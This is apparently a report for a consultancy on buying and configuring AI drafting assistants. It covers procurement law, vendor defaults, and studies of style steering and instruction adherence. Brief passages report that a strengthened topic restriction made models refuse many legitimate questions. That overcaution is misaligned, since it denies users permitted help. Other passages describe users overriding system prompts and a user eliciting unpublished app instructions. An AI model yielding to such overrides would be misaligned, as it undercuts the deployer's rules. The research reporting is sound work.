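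The gap between AI and human pass rates could reflect an AI judge's bias toward AI text, although GPT-4o passed its own emails slightly less often than people's. Length explains part of the gap but apparently not all of it. When models were held to the lengths of human emails, GPT-4o passed 30% of Kimi K2's and 14% of Qwen 3's, against 6% of people's. The human rate is lower here than in the main result, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Three other judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, also scored the strongest models above people.

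All of these checks replace one AI judge with another, and the judges could all favor polished prose in a way that human recipients don't. Some of the human emails would probably have failed with any recipient, such as the one in which a player answered the request for an office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." But without human recipients, the pass rates only measure how people's emails do when a model reads them, which isn't enough to show that people write worse emails to each other.

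Nguyen and colleagues also found that pairs of judges agreed more as the models got larger. The most capable pairs reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, so changing the grading model would also change some of a firm's grades.

Larger models also tended to rank subtle emails higher, while smaller ones favored direct emails. Nguyen and colleagues call this "emergent tact", but their definition of tact reflects a good deal of their own taste. In the private office scenario, any email that mentions the employee's salary gets the lowest mark. In the scenario with the quarrelling marketers, specific solutions count as less tactful than general goals. The definition explained the judges' disagreements less well in two of the five scenarios.

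The disagreement matters for the consultancy's house style. One email to the dismissed engineer compared his design to an "early-2010s mock-up". GPT-4o, Grok 4 Fast and the small Qwen model preferred this email because it was clear and specific. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked it lower because it was harsh. A stronger model could also mark down the note about the Hadley report for doing what the consultancy expects.

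*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference for 2026, one by a person and one that a detection tool classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. (The abstract calls this a full point, but the reported averages differ by 0.3.) People were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention whether others could reproduce the work. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, these gaps reflect different criteria rather than differences in the papers' quality.

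To test how a candidate model judges writing, the firm can reuse pairs from the blind rating in which staff found the two texts equally good. It asks the model which text is better, then asks again with the order reversed, in case the model favors whichever comes first. If the model picks the AI draft in 24 of 30 pairs, it has a preference that staff don't share. The firm can then add headings to a staff note without changing the wording, and have the model score both versions. Any consistent difference in score is due to the layout. To test the model's summaries, the firm only needs to check that they include the fault, the date and the employee's explanation.

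### What vendors publish about defaults

Before running any tests, the firm can use vendors' documents to decide which features to check. Vendors publish behavior specifications, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution, as well as system cards, which accompany new models and report tests, mostly of capability and safety. A system card is therefore more likely to cover flattery than paragraph length. Release notes and vendors' developer guides are usually the best sources on length and layout.

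Three such guides show how much the defaults can vary: OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. System prompts are another source of information about defaults when vendors publish them. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts Anthropic publishes for its consumer apps.

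| Model or product | Stated default | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More concise than earlier models; may skip detailed summaries | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.2 | Generally less verbose than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | "Medium" on a verbosity setting, with "low" suggested for concise answers | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Can elaborate beyond what the task needs | Anthropic |
| Claude app with Fable 5.1 | System prompt asks for brief, focused answers | Willison |
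| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, formatted responses; may repeat phrases across sessions | OpenAI |

These statements suggest that models do not naturally favor brevity. Both vendors described a 2025 model as more concise than its predecessors, and both have since warned that a newer one can write too much. In the HR game, models also wrote longer emails than people did. A consultancy that limits feedback to half a page should expect some drafts to be too long, though nothing in the table suggests that every model writes too much. A model described as "less verbose" is only less verbose than some earlier model, which may have been very wordy.

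Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into a request. Anthropic recommends "high" effort for most tasks on Fable 5, but notes that the model is especially prone to elaborate at higher settings. A firm that tests at low effort to save money, then gives staff the recommended setting, may get longer drafts than it saw in testing. Models in the same family also differ. OpenAI based its advice for the GPT-6 models on Astra's behavior, and recommends a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for "clear, natural writing".

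A product can have different defaults from the model inside it. The instruction to be brief comes from the Claude app, so a firm that sends requests straight to an endpoint (the network address of a vendor's model) can't rely on it. Willison also found that the app followed rules about ending conversations that aren't in the published prompt. When he asked the model about their source, it described more instructions for individual features. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for some other products, including Claude Cowork. The firm should therefore run the paired-task test in the product its staff will use.

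Small changes of wording in these prompts can alter a document's layout. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the old and new formatting rules. With Fable 5, the app was supposed to write reports and documents as prose, using bullet points only on request or where they were "essential for clarity". With Fable 5.1, it may use them where they "help with clarity", but it may not use formatting in personal or emotional chats. Performance feedback is both a business document and a personal matter, so nobody can tell from these rules whether the surveyor's review will have headings.

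Vendors don't always describe changes of style precisely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says customers' existing prompts should work well without changes, yet lists writing style and formatting among the differences from Fable 5. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that testers found the next version to "communicate more clearly" than past models. A firm can't check that claim without knowing what the testers read and what they counted as clear.

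A firm can check its own drafts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises readers to start with the section that matches the behavior they observe, which is a sensible way to read any vendor's guide. If a vendor states no default for length or tone, the drafts are the firm's only evidence. The firm should store them with the model's exact name, the product, the effort setting and the date.

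## Procurement questions and contract terms

The consultancy's stored drafts show how a model wrote on the day of the test. Once the firm signs, the contract governs what the vendor may change and how much warning it must give. The US federal government has published the most detailed terms of this kind. Their structure is worth borrowing, although they mainly cover accuracy, political bias and data handling, and barely address how candid, long or uniform a document should be.

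### What US agencies ask vendors for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models.

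The order sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is thin or conflicting. Under "ideological neutrality", developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

The assistant's draft about the surveyor would probably satisfy both, because "occasional challenges with timeline management" is true and nonpartisan. A model could fully meet the federal standard and still make every review at the consultancy vaguer.

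Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles

Of these, the developer guides are the likeliest to mention length or layout.

An agency that needs more assurance can ask for "enhanced" disclosures. These include the system prompts that tell the model how to handle incomplete or disputed information, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and the controls customers can adjust. If the vendor resells another company's model, the agency can also ask what the vendor has added, such as its own system prompt, filters or fine-tuning. The consultancy would most want to know about these additions, because a software firm's unseen instruction to "keep feedback constructive" could change a draft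 as much as the choice of model does.

Vought tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles, so they are a poor way to learn about a model's stylistic habits, such as putting three headings in every draft. However, an agency may use the answers more broadly to compare offers if it announces its criteria in advance, and those criteria could in theory include house style.

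The requirements apply to new contracts, including those for software that contains a language model, but not to national security systems. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, before they exercise an option to extend them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to give their staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. To support that remedy, Vought tells agencies to state in the contract that the disclosure requirements are material to eligibility and payment. A private buyer can include the same kind of term to give the vendor more reason to answer questions properly, since its payment would depend on the answers.

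### The limits of vendor self-evaluation

Most of this information comes from the vendor. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB set no minimum level of detail, so vendors can answer in generalities. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for instance, describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged flattery and political bias in the card it later published for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail about remedies, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

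The vendor's own test scores are a bigger problem, because a company can tune its model to do well on popular benchmarks. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that someone independent should evaluate AI systems. OMB memorandum M-25-22 requires independent evaluation, but Hickok points out that the newer M-26-04 doesn't mention it. The omission may matter less because Vought presents M-26-04 as a complement to M-25-22, which remains in force.

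Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long campaigned for stricter procurement rules, and some of the criticism goes too far. Agencies must have a reporting process for their own staff, so the complaint that user reports go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act, applies only to the vendor's feedback channel. The objection about existing contracts is stronger, because the 18-month contract xAI signed in September 2025, at $0.42 per agency, could run until early 2027 without anyone having to amend it.

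Independent evaluation wouldn't be enough to protect a workplace's norms either. An outside auditor could test a model for political bias without visiting the customer, but wouldn't know that "I think" shows who made a judgment at this consultancy. Only the buyer has the baseline, so it needs the right to run its own tests.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, has added a version of that right to its contract terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the agency issued the clause in late September 2026 as a deviation from its own acquisition rules. The clause could therefore take effect on October 19, before the formal rulemaking that may make it permanent. Contracting officers must use it in new contracts and may add it to existing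 ones.

GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This includes document and productivity tools, so the clause would cover an assistant that drafts an agency's performance reviews. It does not apply if only the contractor uses the model, for its internal work. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to every contract for AI capabilities.

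In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for technology buyers, Zava (2026) identifies the contract provisions that matter when a model changes.

| Event | What the contractor owes the agency |
|---|---|
| The contractor replaces or withdraws a model | Reasonable efforts to provide the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs, for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) |
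| Another company controls the withdrawal | Notice within five business days of hearing about it, and best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available |
| The contractor identifies a material change for the worse in performance, truthfulness or safeguards | Notice within seven calendar days, describing the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects |
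| The agency wants to run its own automated tests | Best efforts to provide tools for testing the live system as its users have it |

All these duties fall on the company that signed the contract, which may be the model's developer or a reseller. If government data goes through the model, that company must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run it. A private customer of the same vendor gets no rights from the clause.

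Winvale, a consultancy for government contractors, described the 30 and 15 days in an early draft as something contractors "must" provide. By September, contractors only had to make reasonable efforts to provide them, so one that tries and fails may not be in breach.

GSA kept some strong rights. It can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. However, GSA capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause. The cap is 25% of the affected order, which is $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

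The clause is less useful as a guide to describing good output. It requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritize objectivity, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means and that different people could read it very differently. A private contract that asked for drafts "consistent with our values" would have the same problem. Both sides can check a more specific term, such as "names the missed deadline in at least 32 of our 40 test drafts".

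### Why notice without a test period is weak

The consultancy learns from a retirement notice when its model will be replaced, but not how the successor writes. Suppose managers write reviews throughout June, and on May 20 the vendor announces that a new model will replace the current one on June 19. If the firm had access to both models from the day of the announcement, it could run its forty tasks in May, discover that the new drafts leave out missed deadlines, and adjust its system prompt before most managers begin.

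Without that access, the firm first sees the new model's drafts on June 19. By then many managers have finished their reviews, so some employees get feedback in the old style and others in the new. That round of reviews is also less useful for later comparisons because it mixes two models. The firm's stored drafts would still show how the old model wrote, but managers couldn't keep using that model while someone fixed the prompt.

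Notice of a change for the worse has a further weakness because the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the problem. If a vendor changes a model on June 1 and identifies the harm on July 10, notice on July 17 would be on time, 46 days after the change. If the vendor's tests never detect the problem, it may never give notice.

A contract modeled on the GSA clause might not cover changes of style. OpenAI's May 2026 update made GPT-5.5 Instant less wordy. OpenAI presumably regarded this as an improvement, but shorter drafts could still alter what the consultancy's managers leave out. The firm would have a clear right to notice of such a change only if the contract also listed length, tone and layout.

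Access to a successor model can be of little use if the buyer loses its testing tools at the same time. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30 as well. A firm that kept its test cases only in that dashboard would have had to rebuild them before it could compare any models.

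### What the EU AI Act adds

European law gives some firms documentation that they would otherwise have to negotiate for. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide up-to-date information to companies that build those models into AI systems. Annex XII of the Act lists the contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is for, and its acceptable use policy
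- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- what a company needs in order to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data

These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

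The consultancy's rights depend on how it uses the model. If it buys a finished assistant, Article 53 gives the right to the documents to the software firm that built the assistant, not to the consultancy. If it builds its own review tool on a vendor's endpoint, it may count as the tool's provider and have that right itself. In either case, the documents would contain little about norms. For example, they have to include the maximum length of an output, but don't have to include the usual length.

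The Act imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended to evaluate workers' performance or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. An employer that deploys such a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

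Those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new start date is December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

Many deployers will fall outside the high-risk rules even then. Staff who draft client reports or ordinary emails with an assistant aren't using a high-risk system. The rules also exempt some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, or that improve work a person has already finished, provided they pose no significant risk and don't profile anyone. An assistant that corrects the grammar of a manager's completed note might qualify, but one that scores the surveyor's performance for the year almost certainly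 would not. Drafting feedback from a list of facts is harder to classify. A firm that turns a general assistant into an appraisal system may take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

The exception for improving finished work is based on the assumption that tidying a text doesn't change its substance. The minimal-edit tests showed that models sometimes do change it. A deployer could therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules while using an assistant that removes criticism from its reviews.

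### Questions and terms for a private buyer

Since neither set of rules covers workplace norms, a buyer has to raise them itself. The consultancy could put these questions to each vendor before signing:

1. Which dated version of which model will answer our staff, and can the product switch to another model by itself?
2. Who adds instructions before a request reaches the model, and may we read them?
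3. What do those instructions say about length, tone, headings and criticism?
4. Which defaults can our administrator change, and could an update reset them?
5. What did you change in the past year, and how did you tell customers?
6. Can we run our own tasks in the product exactly as our staff will use it?
7. What can we take with us if we leave, and what will you delete?

A vendor may refuse to show its instructions, but can still say whether they mention tone. The firm should get the answers in writing and attach them to the contract. It can then propose terms like these, with a lawyer's help:

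| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Version pinning | "The vendor will answer our requests with the dated version named in this order until that version retires." |
| Change log | "The vendor will send us a dated description of any change to the model, its own instructions, or default length, tone or layout before making it." |
| Overlap period | "For at least 30 days before a replacement, we may use both versions with our own settings." |
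| Own test set | "We may test the live product and keep the results. The vendor may not train on our test material." |
| Exit | "If a replacement fails the agreed test, we may leave without penalty. The vendor will export our prompts and templates, then delete its copies and any fine-tuned model." |

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the vendor can later attach to a newer one. The Claude version that retired in November, for example, had September 29, 2025 in its name. Pinning keeps the trained model the same but not the product around it, so it is most useful when the firm sends requests directly to an endpoint. Pinning would not have prevented OpenAI's January 2026 system-prompt change, so the change log should cover both the model and the product.

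A thirty-day overlap in August would do the consultancy little good if the people who judge the drafts are on holiday, so it could ask the vendor not to replace the model during the consultancy's two review rounds. It should also specify that the new version will run with the consultancy's own system prompt and settings, since a separate demonstration could produce different drafts.

The test needs a pass mark that allows for chance. Suppose the current model names the missed deadline in 34 of 40 drafts, each for a different task. If the successor were equally good, its score would be lower by eight or more only about once in a hundred tests, so the contract could treat a fall of that size as a failure. Vendors will usually accept a customer's right to leave after a failure more readily than they will guarantee a style of writing, and the consultancy is also more likely to use that right.

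A precedence clause should state that these terms override the vendor's standard online terms. Otherwise the vendor may be able to rely on a general right to change its service at any time.

Leaving a vendor doesn't restore the habits employees had before they used its model. Managers who have come to regard "Areas for Growth" as the proper heading for criticism, for example, may ask the next assistant to use it.

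### What a small customer can realistically obtain

A firm with a few hundred staff should expect much less than this from a large model developer. Even the US government, a far bigger customer, settled for "reasonable efforts" on access to a successor model. A small firm is unlikely to win a veto over updates, a promise to keep an old model running or a full copy of the vendor's system prompt.

A customer can still get several of these protections without negotiating, by choosing the right product. Some vendors already offer dated versions and publish retirement dates to all customers. If the successor is already on sale when the vendor gives notice, the customer can use both models during the notice period. Anthropic's 61-day notice period would then provide twice the overlap GSA asks for with a major version. A ready-made chat app usually gives the customer less control. ChatGPT, for example,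 switched away from the GPT-5.1 models automatically.

A smaller software firm that builds on someone else's model may be more willing to negotiate, because a few hundred users matter more to it. It can't control when the developer retires the underlying model, but it can name the model, disclose the instructions it gives the model, and forward the developer's notices within five business days, as GSA's contractors must. It may also be able to let the consultancy try the new model before the switch, or delay the switch until a review round is over.

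The remaining protections depend mostly on the buyer. The consultancy can assign someone to read the release notes, and it can store its prompts, test cases and past drafts on its own computers. It can also buy a monthly or one-year subscription instead of a three-year one, even at a higher price, and set the renewal date a month or two after a review round so it can judge recent drafts before renewing.

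## What a system prompt can and cannot correct

The consultancy can usually write its own system prompt, whatever the contract allows, such as "Half a page. Name one event and its date." Repeating the forty paired tasks with that prompt shows how much it narrows the gap between the model's drafts and house practice, and what else it changes. For example, an instruction that shortens the surveyor's review may also remove the sentence about the subcontractor's bad data.

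### Scoring the correction and its side effects

Chang and colleagues used their measures of length, reading grade, formality and lexical diversity to score both. They treat a text as a point in space, with one coordinate for each feature. To put the features on a common scale, they set 0 and 1 at the ends of the middle 95% of values in a reference collection. The consultancy's old notes average 180 words with a standard deviation of 60, so for length, 0 would be about 60 words and 1 about 300.

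Every request then involves three points: the source text *s*, the target *t* and the model's output *o*. Chang and colleagues compute three scores from them:

- Steering error is the distance between output and target: ‖t − o‖
- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change: |(t − o) · (t − s)| ÷ ‖t − s‖²
- The side-effect share, which they call orthogonality, is the error at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved, ‖o − s‖

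Suppose a manager asks the assistant to make a note less formal and leave its length alone.

| | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.6 | 0.5 (180 words) |
| Target | 0.4 | 0.5 (180 words) |
| Output | 0.45 | 0.3 (132 words) |

The manager asked for a drop of 0.2 in formality and no change in length. Formality dropped by 0.15 and length changed by 0.2, so the steering error is √(0.05² + 0.2²), or 0.206. The drop in formality was 0.05 too small, which gives a miscalibration of 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. The text moved √(0.15² + 0.2²), or 0.25, so the unrequested change in length gives a side-effect share of 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 0.8. Someone who checked only the formality score would think the edit had gone fairly well and miss that the note had lost 48 words.

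To score a system prompt, the firm can use the model's unprompted draft as the source, the manager's original note as the target and the prompted draft as the output. It should score each task before averaging, because otherwise drafts that are too long on half the tasks and too short on the rest could average out to a perfect length. Chang and colleagues also limit every feature's score to between 0 and 1. The firm shouldn't do this, because a 310-word draft would then get the same length score as a 500-word one.

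### How close models came to the target

Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and TV recaps, and set 32 goals for each. Each of the 2,048 requests called for changes to three of four features and no change to the fourth. For instance, a model might have to make a text longer, slightly more formal and much less varied in vocabulary. In the main comparison, the prompt also told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

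Choosing feature levels at random gave a median steering error of 0.770. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects barely decreased with size, and the lowest median side-effect share for any model was still 0.718.

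When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, the model tended to make it more formal as a side effect. Its median error was 0.404 on requests that fitted this tendency and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as "harder to read but less formal". A house style that combines features in an unusual way may therefore be harder to achieve. The consultancy's style may be one example, since its notes are informal but exact.

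Changing the wording of the prompt helped little. The researchers tried giving Llama 3.1 8B specific advice ("reduce the use of contractions") or asking it to plan its edits first. The best combination cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every wording. That combination left out the instruction to change nothing else, which suggests that such an instruction can make a model too cautious about the change the user wants.

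Repeated sampling worked better. The researchers had the same small model write several versions and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, its median error was 0.404, lower than that of any model with one attempt. Each further doubling, up to 128 attempts, lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a way to pick the best version. A program can do that for length, but at the consultancy a manager would have to read four drafts to find the one that describes the late report fairly.

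Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for landing near the target. To keep the experiment simple, they used only reading grade and formality and asked for a change in one of them. These are averages over 1,024 requests about texts the model hadn't seen in training:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
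| Before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before fine-tuning | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Fine-tuning mostly corrected the size of the change but left side effects at the same level. The side-effect figure before training was low partly because the original model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and unchanged texts have no side effects. After training, the model no longer did this.

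The fine-tuned model also handled requests that combined features in unusual ways about as well as ordinary ones, but the figures suggest this was mainly because side effects increased on the ordinary ones. The side-effect share rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on ordinary combinations and barely changed on unusual ones, from 0.330 to 0.317. The researchers instead interpreted the similar performance as better independent control. In one example, the model learned to sound informal by adding phrases like "totally getting roasted", which lengthened its sentences from an average of 23 words to 33 and made the passage harder to read by nearly three school grades.

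These results come from older models: GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026, which may well do better. The requests were also more unusual than most office requests, because Chang and colleagues deliberately gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones. A firm can't estimate its own error rate from this study, but it can use the same scores in its own tests.

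### Outputs a model can write but users can't reach

A vendor can often show that its model can write a blunt, specific half-page note, but that doesn't establish that a manager will get one. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) splits a user's disappointment into two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the best imaginable output and the best output the model can write. The steerability gap is the difference between the best output the model can write and what the user gets.

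To measure the second gap alone, they had a model write something and then asked people to make the same model write it again. In the text version, 62 people tried to reproduce 118 restyled news headlines using one of five models from 2024. They had five attempts each and couldn't use words that appeared only in the target headline. Other people who saw the results said they would be "very satisfied" only 17% of the time. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

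The ban on the target's own words made the task harder than office work, where a manager can paste in the phrase he wants. In a larger experiment with image generators, people's best attempt beat their first. But when a language model reworded the first prompt the same number of times, without seeing the target or the results, it achieved 52% of that improvement. Much of what looks like learning to prompt can come from making several attempts and keeping the luckiest. The consultancy should therefore adjust its system prompt on twenty of its tasks and test the final version on the other twenty.

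### Making an instruction count for more

If a model follows the system prompt only halfway, the obvious remedy is to make the prompt stronger. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, did this arithmetically. A language model scores every possible next word, or piece of a word, before choosing one. They computed those scores twice, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerated the difference:

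adjusted score = custom score + α × (custom score − default score)

At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and higher values push it further from its default. The authors tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When asked to write at a given age level, the unadjusted models missed the intended reading grade by 1.7 to 3.4 grades, and the authors report that the models consistently wrote above the target. Setting α to 1 reduced the miss to between 1.5 and 2.7 grades.

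The stronger setting made some results worse. Compared with no adjustment, all five models followed more formatting and length rules at α = 1, but four of them followed fewer at α = 2. In another test, the system prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. For Llama 3.1 8B, α = 1 raised refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 61%, but lowered acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 73%. Acceptance fell at α = 1 for every model in Dong and colleagues' table, although they describe it as stable.

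*DIAL* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, describes a small add-on trained to let a user set how strongly a written instruction, such as "Keep it short", applies. The researchers report that scores for style and persona rose steadily with the setting. Both methods need access to a model's inner workings. A consultancy that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could try them, but one that buys a finished assistant can change only the wording of its instructions.

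### Judgments and languages

A system prompt can also change a model's opinions, and by different amounts in different languages. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues asked models about government actions that restricted a right, such as freedom of movement during a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (strongly reject the action) to 5 (strongly endorse it). One system prompt called the model a staunch defender of individual rights, and another called it a staunch defender of government authority.

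In English, switching between those two prompts moved the average answer by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no system prompt and almost 5 when prompted to act as a defender of authority. Claude Sonnet 4's answers moved least, reaching only 2.4 under the same prompt, and they shifted less in English than in Romanian or Chinese. Language affected answers even without a system prompt, with GPT-3.5 averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi for the same scenarios.

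These prompts were extreme, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and government powers are a very different subject from performance reviews. Still, a firm with offices in Madrid and London can't assume that a prompt tested in English will make the Spanish drafts equally candid. It should also be wary of openings added for tone, such as "You are a supportive HR partner", because they may also change the judgment in a review.

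### When the manager asks for something else

Suppose a consultancy uses its system prompt to tell a model to mention a surveyor's missed deadline, but the surveyor's manager, who dreads discussing it, types "leave out the late report". OpenAI's published rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's, but models differ in how reliably they apply that order.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts of this kind. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases. Among the twelve configurations the paper details, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. The average was 93.8% when the system prompt limited the model to permitted topics, but only 68.7% when it required certain details from a record and the user asked to omit them. The manager's request is a conflict of the second kind.

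Firmer wording raised compliance on a matched set of direct conflicts, from 78.3% for a plainly stated rule to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, partly because the model then had to deliver the refusal as well as obey the rule.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, mostly about format and style, such as bulleted against numbered lists. The models followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing contradicted them. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt in anywhere from 10% of cases (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96%. The researchers also tested the conflicts with both instructions in the user's message. Three models followed an instruction less often when it was in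 the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, so moving a house rule to the system prompt could make it less effective. An authoritative tone raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

A deployer has to decide which of its instructions users can override. For example, a manager with a complicated case may have good reason to ask for a full page. The deployer can write these decisions into the system prompt: "Half a page unless the manager asks for more. Always include missed deadlines, even if the manager asks you to leave them out." It can then test both instructions by adding a contrary request to some of its tasks.

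### Fading over a long conversation

Most of these tests use a single request, but a manager may write twelve reviews in one chat. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a rule about form or style at the start of a 50-turn conversation, then asked ordinary questions. The share of answers that followed the rule fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when they gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when they added the rules one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compliance fell by up to 12% with one rule and 40% when rules accumulated. Compliance returned to its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one.

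Those rules were in the user's messages, and the program dropped the oldest part of a conversation when it grew too long for a model's memory, so some models may no longer have had access to the rules. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, put the instructions in the system prompt, and their effect still weakened. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Over 28 messages, the average rating of the student's symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54.

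Reminders slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the full persona description cut the rate of decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22–27%. The most effective method, which cut it by 87%, used a second model to compare recent messages with the intended behavior and write a correction for any lapses. Each reminder applied to one reply, and the benefit was brief. Ratings rose by 0.8 on average across stretches that included a full repetition and fell by 5.2 across stretches without one.

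Playing a distracted student takes a model further from its usual manner than keeping to a half-page limit does, so house rules may last longer than the student role did. *Drift No More?* (2025) also models drift as staying within bounds rather than worsening indefinitely, although Leins and colleagues' unprompted conversations were still declining at the end.

The simplest remedy for the consultancy is to start a new conversation for each employee. Where that isn't practical, the product could repeat the house rules before each draft. To check whether the assistant still follows the rules, the consultancy could run some of the forty tasks as the first request in a conversation and again as the tenth. This is a better check than asking the assistant whether it remembers the rules, since *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to recite its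 constraints from its tendency to follow them.

### Testing one instruction at a time

System prompts tend to grow. Somebody dislikes a draft, adds a line, and nobody later knows which lines still do anything. To find out, the firm runs its tasks with the full prompt and then once more for each instruction, with that instruction removed. Here is an invented result, in which every list of facts includes a missed deadline and the employee's explanation for it:

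| Version of the prompt | Average words | Names the deadline | Gives the explanation | Uses headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules | 172 | 35 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Without "Half a page at most" | 268 | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Without "Name one event and its date" | 165 | 17 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
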